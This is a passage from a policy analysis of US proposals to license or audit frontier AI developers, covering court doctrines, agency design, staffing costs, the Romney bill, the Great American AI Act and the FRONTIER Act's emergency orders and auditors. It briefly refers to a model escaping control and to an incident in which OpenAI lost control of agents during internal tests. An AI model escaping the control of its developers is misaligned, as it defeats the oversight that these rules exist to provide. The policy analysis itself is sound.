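For forty years, federal judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of any ambiguous statute it administered. The Supreme Court ended this rule, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, eleven weeks after CAIP launched its bill. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

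Suppose the agency interprets "very near the frontier" to cover the best thirty models, and the developer of the twentieth-best model argues that it covers only the best three. Before *Loper Bright*, a court would have upheld the agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. Now a judge with no special knowledge of AI would have to decide which interpretation is better.

Congress can avoid this by explicitly giving the choice to the agency. In *Loper Bright*, the Court accepted that a statute may authorise an agency to define a term. A judge then checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and had good reasons. The 2024 bill's power to update technical definitions looks like this kind of authorisation, so the bill is in a stronger legal position than its date suggests. It would be safer still if it explicitly let the Administrator decide by rule which models count as near the frontier,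 up to some maximum number.

Under the major-questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal on the basis of a little-used clause. A statute that plainly requires permits for frontier models would meet this test for those permits. The 2024 bill's catch-all emergency power to take "any other actions" consistent with the statute is more vulnerable. In 2021 the Court blocked a national ban on evictions that health officials had based on a general power to control disease. It might similarly refuse to let an Administrator use the catch-all power to forbid the publication of research.

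The doctrine is a much greater obstacle to licensing without a new law. The Commerce Department could not simply announce that CAISI will license models. This favors the approach of Gladstone and CAIP, which both wanted Congress to create the power.

Congress also has to give an agency a guiding standard, which the Supreme Court calls an intelligible principle. The Court applied this test generously in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), when it let the telecommunications regulator keep setting the charge that pays for rural phone and internet service. The 2024 bill lets the agency define "extremely high-concern" systems but lists factors for it to consider, which should be enough to meet the test. Three justices dissented in the 2025 case, so a future Court could be stricter.

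### One administrator or a commission

Many American regulators are commissions, usually with five members who serve staggered terms and no more than three from one party. When CAIP wrote its first bill, a commission had a legal advantage over a single head. The Supreme Court had decided in *Seila Law* (2020) that the president could dismiss the CFPB's director at will, but a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, still allowed Congress to protect members of some commissions from dismissal without good cause.

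The Court removed that advantage on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it overruled *Humphrey's Executor* six to three and held that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for any reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises it must answer to the president. He counted the FTC's work of issuing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court as executive. A frontier AI agency would do at least the first two, whether one person or several ran it.

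On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which an agency founded in the 2020s would lack. Justice Sotomayor asked in her dissent why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

A president could therefore fire an Administrator, or a whole commission, for approving a political opponent's model. With that power, the White House would keep the control over frontier releases that the Center for American Progress objects to, even under a permit statute. However, a president who wanted to overrule the agency might at least have to fire someone publicly.

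The AI Judges' position is less certain. They would probably be "inferior officers", meaning officials whom a department head appoints and supervises. The Court did not say whether the president can dismiss such officers directly, and the dissenters predicted "chaos" while lower courts decide the question. If the president can dismiss them, choosing panels at random will do little to protect an unpopular applicant.

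A commission still has some advantages, because its members have to vote and a dissenter can publish reasons. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a quorum or a supermajority. If a five-member commission needed four votes to act, at least one member from the minority party would have to agree.

A four-vote rule could backfire at a licensing agency, though. President Trump dismissed both Democrats on the FTC in March 2025. If the same happened at a commission with this rule, the remaining members could not act. When the FTC cannot act, companies carry on as before because it brings no new cases. A licensing agency in that position would approve nothing, which would halt new frontier models. Senators could produce the same result by refusing to confirm anyone. The National Labor Relations Board lacked a quorum for most of 2025.

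After *Slaughter*, a single Administrator seems the better choice for a federal agency. A commission acts more slowly, which matters in an emergency, and no longer offers much independence. Congress would do better to restrain the Administrator by requiring published criteria, written reasons and prompt court review. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules of this kind.

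States have more freedom to protect commissioners from dismissal, because *Slaughter* concerns the powers of the US president. The California Attorney General's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* describes a proposed measure for a state commission that could issue emergency orders, audit companies and fine them up to 20 percent of their California revenue. Registration fees and annual assessments would support its work. California could protect these commissioners if its own constitution allows it, though Congress could still override the state's AI rules.

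### A new agency or an existing one

Gladstone's plan has more institutions than CAIP's because the AI Observatory and the AI Safety Task Force, which would oversee the interim rules, would start work before Congress created FAISA. Harris and colleagues concede that existing offices could absorb some functions, but their example is the international work, which suggests that they were less willing to fold FAISA itself into another department. CAISI, which the Institute for Progress calls the government's primary hub for tracking advanced AI, already does much of what they wanted from the Observatory.

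thezvi asked someone who knew how bills and government work to read the 2024 draft. That person's one big objection was to the new agency, because an existing one would be better at administration, management and enforcement. thezvi found this plausible but thought a new agency might move faster, develop its own culture and attract better people. He left the question open.

A new agency can be slow to start. The CFPB took a full year to open after its founding statute passed, even with help from the Treasury. But an office inside a large department depends on how much its superiors care about it. Cuts threatened CAISI in 2025, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* reports that it lost Chris Fall and the prominent safety researcher Paul Christiano in 2026. The FRONTIER Act would not use CAISI. One line in the bill's definitions creates an under secretary, whom the commerce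 secretary would appoint without a Senate vote.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission is a possible model for a compromise, since it is part of the Energy Department but makes its own decisions and has its own budget. An AI agency could similarly use the Commerce Department's payroll, offices and lawyers at first, while having a separate appropriation and its own hiring powers.

### Whether the conflict rules cancel the pay rules

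The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* lists slow hiring and uncompetitive pay among the reasons the government struggles to recruit AI experts. The 2024 model bill would let the agency hire faster than usual and pay 150 percent of base pay in many posts.

The value of 150 percent of base pay depends on whether "base" includes the supplement for Washington's high wages. With the supplement, the ordinary federal scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, and 150 percent of that is $292,800. Without it, the top of the scale was about $162,700, and 150 percent of that is about $244,000. The definition could therefore change a senior engineer's pay by almost $49,000 a year.

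Both figures are far below what a frontier lab pays. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, on top of salaries. The higher pay would help the agency compete with universities, non-profits and ordinary software companies, but it would attract people from the labs only if they had other reasons to come.

The conflict-of-interest rules for senior staff would affect many such people. According to thezvi, senior staff could not own AI-related stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years. After leaving the agency, they could not lobby for three years and could accept only "reasonable compensation". He worries about officials moving back and forth between the government and the companies, but he also worries that these rules are too harsh.

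Christiano left OpenAI in January 2021 and joined CAISI's predecessor in April 2024, so he would have met the three-year rule with about three months to spare. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and both became leaders there. The American rule would have barred both from a senior post when they joined.

The rule also favours people whose inside knowledge is old. Someone who took a senior post in October 2026 would have had to leave the labs by October 2023, seven months after GPT-4 was released. Academics and staff of independent testing groups can have more recent experience, but few of them have seen how a lab protects its weights or decides to stop a training run. Lower-ranking reviewers could come straight from a lab, but the agency could not promote them to senior posts until three years after they had left the lab,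 which would make the job less attractive to ambitious people.

The ban on stocks has a better justification, because an official should not be able to get rich by approving a permit. Federal criminal law already forbids federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. But lab employees may hold most of their wealth in private company shares that they can't always sell. The bill should also say whether "related stocks" includes index funds, since Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet make up a large part of the US stock market. Existing ethics rules generally exempt diversified funds.

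The lobbying ban would deter few engineers, who seldom plan to become lobbyists. Lawyers and policy specialists would notice it more, because it is longer than the one-year limit that already applies to most senior federal officials. The limit on later earnings could hurt recruitment more. If a regulator decides that $1.5 million a year is not "reasonable compensation", a researcher who joins the agency may be giving up any return to a frontier lab.

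The conflict rules would exclude many of the senior experts whom the pay rules are meant to attract. Congress could keep the three-year gap for the Administrator and the appeal board, who deal with every company. For judges and technical managers, it could require a sale of shares, a one-year gap and three years without work on a former employer's applications. That would give most of the protection while excluding fewer experts. A judge who came from OpenAI, for example, could be recused from OpenAI's cases, because the agency picks its panels at random and can pick someone else.

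### What comparable bodies cost

When CAIP announced the 2025 model bill, it promised a team of government experts but did not say how large the team would be. Existing bodies give a rough idea of the cost.

The Institute for Progress puts CAISI's current operating budget at about $15 million, which includes a temporary loan from a government technology fund. It estimates that each technical employee costs $350,000 a year, including benefits and administration, and adds 10 percent for other overhead. Contractors and computing then cost a further 18 percent of the total. On these assumptions,

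cost per employee = $350,000 × 1.1 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000

so $15 million would pay for about 33 people. The same method gives the other estimated headcounts in the table.

| Body | Annual budget | Staff | Can it license? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026 | $15 million | About 33 (estimate) | No |
| CAISI as the Institute for Progress would fund it | $84 million | About 185 (estimate) | No |
| Enlarged CAISI proposed by the Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | Up to 340 (estimate) | No |
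| UK AI Security Institute in 2025 | About £66 million | More than 100 technical staff | No |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025 | About $950 million | About 2,800 | Yes |

The president's budget request for 2027 would raise CAISI's funding to $27 million, close to the $26 million the Institute for Progress considers the minimum for useful work. However, the request predates the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A draft bill of June 2026 proposed $100 million a year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

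The Institute for Progress also calculates that matching the share of government spending Britain devotes to AI evaluation would cost the United States $850 million a year. This seems high. Public spending totals about £1.3 trillion in Britain, and US federal spending is about $7 trillion, so a British budget of £66 million corresponds to about $355 million. The larger figure must be based on a different British budget or a narrower measure of government spending. On either figure, Britain spends a much larger share of its budget on AI evaluation than the United States does.

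The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is an example of a mature licensing agency. It oversees more than 90 power reactors, keeps inspectors at the plants and regulates nuclear material in hospitals and industry. Its reviews are slow by the standards of AI. Its safety review of NuScale's small reactor design took about three and a half years. The companies it regulates pay most of its budget through fees.

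### How many reviewers the permits would need

The number of reviewers a permit system needs is

reviewers = models per year × applications per model × reviewer-months per application ÷ 10

where each reviewer has ten working months a year after leave and training. The table below applies this to the 2024 model bill. Each new model needs the four permits, and some models need further deployment permits after substantial updates. Half of the staff review applications, while the rest write rules, inspect sites, track chips, go to court and manage the agency. Every employee costs $454,000. These assumptions are illustrative and do not come from CAIP.

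| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| New high-concern models a year | 10 | 25 | 60 |
| Applications per model | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Reviewer-months per application | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Total applications | 40 | 150 | 600 |
| Reviewers | 24 | 135 | 720 |
| All staff | 48 | 270 | 1,440 |
| Annual cost | $22 million | $123 million | $654 million |

The middle case corresponds to five or six companies that each release four or five new models a year. Nine reviewer-months per application amounts to three judges and one or two technical evaluators working full-time for the 60 days that the bill allows.

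If each model in the middle case had ten substantial updates a year instead of two, the agency would receive 350 applications and cost about $286 million. A clear definition of "substantial" would therefore save more money than most changes to the agency's structure. ControlAI's application licence is far more sensitive to volume. If the regulator spent only one day on each of the 20,000 applications that OpenAI's customers might send, it would need about 100 people for those alone.

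With its present budget, CAISI could handle about 18 of the middle case's applications a year, enough for three models. With $84 million, it could handle about 100, enough for 17 models, if it dropped much of its other work. Even then, the backlog would grow each year by a third of that year's applications.

Fees could cover the agency's whole cost, which in the middle case is about $4.9 million per new model. That is similar to the fee of more than $4 million that the Food and Drug Administration charges for a new drug application, and about 3.5 percent of what the company in the permit example spends on chips. thezvi thinks any fee large enough to matter would be outrageous. A $4.9 million fee would hardly matter to the largest labs, but it would add 70 percent to the cost of a $7 million training run that unexpectedly reached the high-concern tier. A fee that rose with training compute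 would avoid this.

The 2025 model bill would need a much smaller agency. If it covered 20 models a year, each with one deployment application and two updates, and officials needed three months to check each audit, the agency would need 18 reviewers and about 36 staff in all. That would cost $16 million, roughly what CAISI has now. The work would move to private auditors, who would need about 54 people if each audit took nine months. Developers would presumably pay for them.

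Recruitment may be harder than funding. The 135 reviewers in the middle case would outnumber the 100 or so technical staff at Britain's institute in 2025, and American labs would be bidding for the same people. thezvi notes that the 2024 bill allows for the possibility that the agency will lack the capacity to decide within 60 days. Congress would have to settle what happens to applications still undecided at that point. If they count as approved, an understaffed agency will let through models that nobody has examined, and if they count as refused, a hiring freeze could stop the industry.

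## Proposals that use an existing office and private auditors instead

A permit system stalls if the agency has too few reviewers. Since late 2024, members of both parties in Congress have drafted bills that avoid this problem by not requiring permits. A Commerce Department official would supervise frontier developers, and in the more recent bills private auditors would do most of the checking. Developers would decide when to release a model unless the government stopped them.

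### A review office in the Commerce Department

The earliest of these bills is the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced that December. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to deal with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP that are either general-purpose or designed for work in one of those fields.

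The office would design a test of how much a model helps an attacker, compared with what the attacker could do without a frontier model. The developer would run the test, then send the office the results and a notice that it wants to release the model. The under secretary in charge could open a review, which would have to finish within 90 days, and could prohibit the release if the safeguards were insufficient. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the commerce secretary. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and other violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

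The Romney bill lets a developer release a model unless officials prohibit it, whereas a permit system keeps the model off the market until they approve it. If the office is short of staff, models will therefore come out without a review. The bill also doesn't clearly require the developer to wait for a decision. It forbids the release of a model that the office has already prohibited, but leaves the timetable to later regulations. Unless those regulations set a waiting period, a company could send its notice one day and publish the weights the next. The bill also defines a covered model as one "accessible to users in the United States", which a company might read as excluding a model it has not yet released. Congress could fix both the waiting period and the definition in a sentence or two, but the review would have little value until it did.

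The office would have no separate emergency power. Its reviews start when a company gives notice of a release, so it could not act on a danger discovered a year later, or on an internal test like the one behind the Hugging Face breach. Owners would have to report the location of any data centre that can perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. A slightly smaller data centre could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about a month without being reported.

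The under secretary would need Senate confirmation and experience in national security. Eight agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The under secretary could also hire up to 50 people outside the ordinary federal pay scale. The bill authorises $50 million but doesn't say how many years it covers. At $454,000 per employee, the cost derived earlier from the Institute for Progress's figures, the money would pay for about 110 people for one year. If half of them reviewed models and each review took nine months of one person's time, they could complete about 73 reviews a year, more than enough for 25 new frontier models.

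The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, fifteen days after Romney introduced it.

### Auditors in the Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wanted more oversight of AI, agreed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. On 4 June they released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which is 269 pages long according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A fairly small part of it covers frontier models.

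The draft uses the same 10²⁶ FLOP threshold as the Romney bill and covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, these developers would have to publish a report on each new model when they release it. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework that explains which catastrophic risks they look for, what results would worry them and what they would do about them. California, New York and Illinois have similar laws.

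A duty to publish a framework is weak if the company can write whatever it likes. For example, xAI complies with California's law by publishing what *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls a "barebones" document. To prevent this, the draft would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for frameworks and would require each large developer to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor licensed by CAISI. Every six months, the IVO would check whether the company follows its framework and whether it is doing enough to prevent a catastrophe.

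FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that CAISI would leave the standards agency that now houses it and become something closer to a regulator, with $100 million a year. That would pay for about 220 people, who would license the auditors and write rules on their independence but would not approve models. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the attorney general, who could sue.

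Bullock, who works on AI law at LawAI, thinks this is the best federal framework proposed so far, but he would not pass it as written. He objects that the draft punishes a company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, yet may not require it to act on the auditor's findings. He also objects that it protects whistleblowers only if they report a violation of federal law. An engineer who warned the government about a dangerous but legal training run would have no protection. Trahan's office has said it might fix both problems.

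The rules on transparency and audits would expire after three years. Since companies would have a year to hire their first auditor, each would have only about five audits before the rules expired. An expiry date forces Congress to review whether the system works, but it also discourages people from starting audit firms, because they might lose their only guaranteed customers in 2029 or 2030.

### What the FRONTIER Act changes

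The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. The safety rules went into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. It applies the audits to far fewer companies than the draft did, but lets the government order a developer to stop.

| | Romney bill (2024) | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for review or full audits | Model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
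| Who checks | Commerce Department office | IVO, supervised by CAISI | IVO, supervised by a new under secretary |
| Incident reports | None required | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Power to stop a model | Prohibition after a review | Attorney general can sue | Emergency order from the commerce secretary |
| Money | $50 million | $100 million a year | A registration fee |
| Expiry | None | Three years | None |

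Every company that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would have to publish a report on each release and report serious incidents. A company that has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years would have to publish a framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an outside firm each year to check that it follows the framework. Only companies above the highest thresholds would need an IVO, which would also judge whether their precautions are good enough. The revenue of parent companies and other affiliates counts, so probably half a dozen companies would qualify. A start-up without a product, like Safe Superintelligence, would not, because the Act's thresholds include revenue as well as spending.

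A company registers by filing its ownership and contact details and paying a fee, and it renews the filing each year. Registration differs from a permit because officials have no stated grounds for refusing it. A company that fails to register owes $10,000 a day, which a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every six seconds.

The standard that the auditors would apply is surprisingly permissive. A company's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each of them is. Suppose a model is worth $20 billion a year to its users and has a one in a thousand chance each year of helping someone start a pandemic that kills a million people. Federal agencies commonly value a life at around $13 million when they weigh the costs of a regulation. On that basis the expected loss is

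0.001 × 1,000,000 × $13 million = $13 billion

and the model passes. A more popular model could be even more dangerous and still pass. Most people would probably want a limit on the risk itself, however useful the model is. The under secretary could perhaps add one when writing the minimum requirements for frameworks, but a company would argue that the statute had already settled the matter.

The thresholds can also only go up, because the under secretary must review them every two years and may raise them if they cover harmless models, but cannot lower them. CAIP's 2024 bill had the opposite bias. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 10²⁵ in two years, and a developer that trained only models of that size would have no obligations to the government under the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors may accept this because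 the leading labs will by then have found out what such models can do. But thresholds that cannot be lowered are poorly suited to the danger that a known ability to make weapons will spread.

The Act provides no general funding. The registration fee covers only the cost of registration, so the new under secretary would depend on Congress or the commerce secretary for money to license auditors, read their reports and investigate incidents. The Act also omits the draft's whistleblower section, although Obernolte has sponsored a separate whistleblower bill.

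### How an emergency order would work

The commerce secretary could, under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

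The secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement and without a technical assessment. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this if there was no time. The company would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. The provisional order would expire within 45 days. Before then, the secretary could replace it with a final order, which would have to give written reasons and would last 90 days. The secretary could renew the final order any number of times, but would have to make a new finding each time.

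The government would have to notify Congress within three days of each order and publish the final orders. Anyone who wilfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The company would also owe up to $10 million a day, though the threat of prison would matter more to the largest labs.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its output, so a company could not evade a ban by renaming the model or distilling it into a new one. The order would bind people outside the company only if they knew about it and were working with the company, so strangers who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

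The Act would have worked fairly well in the Hugging Face case. Losing control of a model is a reportable incident, so OpenAI would have had to report by about 23 July, three days after it identified its agents. The secretary could have suspended the internal tests if another attack threatened to do damage on the scale the Act requires. The rival AI Kill Switch Act would not have helped because it explicitly excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

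Court review is the weak part of section 8. A company could not challenge the evidence for a provisional order in court until the secretary had issued a final one, which might take 45 days. If the order shut down a large lab's main product for that long, the lab could lose about $6 billion in sales. The secretary who issued the order, or someone the secretary had picked, would hear the company's objections. A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order only if the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

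Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called CAIP's 2024 bill an unconstitutional prior restraint. The same objection applies here, but less strongly, because companies could release models without asking permission and the secretary would have to identify a particular model and danger. But in the 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court quickly, and 45 days is not quick. The Act does let companies argue immediately that section 8 itself is unconstitutional, but it would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge if a judge could also review the evidence within the first week or two.

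Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the government tried to use another law for that purpose, the company could sue and the restriction would be unenforceable. The sponsors presumably had the export-control action against Anthropic's models in mind. But the clause applies only when imminent catastrophe is a substantial part of the government's reason. An administration that wanted to avoid the hearings and deadlines could cite ordinary national security grounds and continue to use export controls.

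### State laws and the bill's prospects

In exchange for these federal rules, states would lose some of their own. The June draft would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected this to displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks, while the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

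Bullock expects judges to go further. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which only the federal government may do. By the same reasoning, courts would strike down a state law on children's chatbots if companies could obey it only by retraining their models. He is even more concerned about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be more obvious. Congress has found it much harder than the states to pass any AI law, so a mediocre federal deal could last a long time.

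The tech industry's main reply is that fifty sets of rules are expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes, however, that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. A better argument is that a company trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest state would in effect regulate it for the whole country.

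The FRONTIER Act answers part of Bullock's criticism. It overrides state rules only on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, and it explicitly leaves states free to protect children. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers who break the federal rules. However, the override would start immediately, before most of the federal duties, and would never expire. If the Act became law on 1 January 2027, the Commerce Department would have until the end of June to set up a system for incident reports, and the first frameworks would be due in January 2028. The largest developers would have to hire an IVO only if the department licensed one with room for clients. They would then have a year to do so, so the first audit might not happen until 2029.

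Companies might meanwhile argue that they no longer have to obey California's law. The Act overrides state rules that impose "new substantive obligations", but a court might decide that "new" excludes existing laws. Congress could avoid this dispute by letting each state rule stand until its federal replacement takes effect.

In November Trahan proposed a larger change. Her outline would preserve stronger state laws, expand independent verification, create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The power to order corrections would fill the gap that Bullock found in the audit rules. But with stronger state laws preserved, companies would still face different requirements in different states, and avoiding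 that was much of what industry hoped to gain.

The FRONTIER Act's future was uncertain at the start of December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee on the day Obernolte introduced it. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought Congress might combine the pieces of the June package in time for a December floor vote. By late November, Trahan had published her outline but no revised text. If Congress does not pass the bill before 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

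They would then face a different Congress. The midterm elections left Democrats with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going further. He is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

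Some Democrats want to return to licensing. Pramila Jayapal of Washington has proposed federal charters that AI companies would have to renew every ten years, with congressional approval required for any company worth $1 billion or more. The government would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities before release, and inspectors could shut systems down in an emergency. This would give politicians far more influence over individual companies than either FAISA proposal. Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, too few to overcome a filibuster on their own and well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in frontier safety but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because of divided government.

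### Voluntary review and the White House accord

In early June 2026, days before the Great American AI Act draft appeared, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme under the National Security Agency. Developers can let officials test how well an unreleased model carries out cyberattacks. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

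The Center for American Progress argues that a licensing system emerged anyway. It cites the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's models on 12 June and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that has just seen officials force a competitor's model off the market is unlikely to treat such a request as optional.

The administration could answer that no law required OpenAI to comply and that OpenAI might have released the model without penalty. Nobody can check this until a company refuses to comply. But Bullock independently uses the think tank's phrase, "de facto licensing". He leaves open whether the action against Fable 5 was wise, but objects that officials improvised it under laws not written for AI and gave the company no formal way to respond.

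On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026).

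Like the FRONTIER Act, the accord relies on auditors. But because it is voluntary, the government cannot revoke a careless auditor's licence or fine a company that ignores an auditor, and companies can leave when the accord becomes inconvenient. Its advantage is that it is already in place, while the bill has not left committee.

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal calls for an evaluator that could not block a deployment. The company would keep the final decision about its own products, so it has an interest in this design. It also has an interest in rules it can influence. OpenAI and Anthropic both took part in negotiations over the Illinois law, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has argued that similar state laws could create a national standard before Congress acts. Even with industry involvement, the Illinois law is the first in the country to require annual independent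 audits, starting in 2028.

### Whether paid auditors would be strict enough

Auditing saves the government a lot of work. If six companies each produced two regular reports and one extra report a year, and an official spent three months reviewing each report, the Commerce Department would need five or six reviewers. CAIP's 2024 bill would need about 135 in the earlier middle case. Even with 50 staff to license auditors, write rules and investigate incidents, the office would cost about $23 million a year. The experts would work for the auditors, which can pay more than the government.

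One drawback of this arrangement is that nobody outside the company has to examine a model before its release. A lab that brings out four or five models a year would release two or three of them between regular reports. The IVO monitors the company continuously and must send another report within seven days if it decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. But by then the model may have been public for weeks, and if it is open-weight, nobody can recall it. The CAIP bills and the Romney bill all put a government decision closer to release.

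A report that finds problems also leads to little action. The IVO sends its findings to the company and the under secretary at the same time. The company has 14 days to explain what it will do, the IVO has another seven to say whether that is enough, and the company must report to the under secretary by day 30. The FRONTIER Act punishes a company that misses these deadlines, but does not clearly punish one that meets them and then declines to fix the problem. If the danger is imminent, the IVO must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and an emergency order may follow. Many dangers, such as poor protection against theft of the weights, will be serious but not imminent. For these, the government would have little more than publicity until Congress added the power Trahan proposed in November to order corrections.

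Illinois lets each company hire and pay its own auditor, and Bullock predicts that auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The problem might be worse in a federal market, because it would be tiny. If three auditors shared six large clients equally, an auditor that lost one client would lose half its business.

The FRONTIER Act has several defences against this, which are stricter than anything banks faced when they paid for credit ratings before 2008. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry before it gets a licence. It can lose the licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the company ignored its advice. This gives auditors a good reason to report problems in writing. An IVO must also have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The under secretary can order an extra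 assessment to see whether another auditor reaches the same conclusion, and the Government Accountability Office would report each year on how independent the auditors are.

On the other hand, the Act protects auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, not carelessness, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The sponsors could reasonably reply that no insurer would cover a small audit firm against billions of dollars in damage, so without immunity nobody would take the job. A cap on damages would be a better compromise, since the firm would still be liable for some of the damage.

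Congress could also stop developers from choosing their auditors. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to certain securities, because banks had shopped around for favourable ratings, but the final law only ordered a study. Assignment would be easier in AI, where there are perhaps six companies. The under secretary could pick each company's IVO and set the fee. The company would still pay, but it could not reward a lenient auditor with another contract. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary write rules on conflicts of interest, but it also requires each developer to "retain" an auditor, so a company could argue that it has the right to choose.
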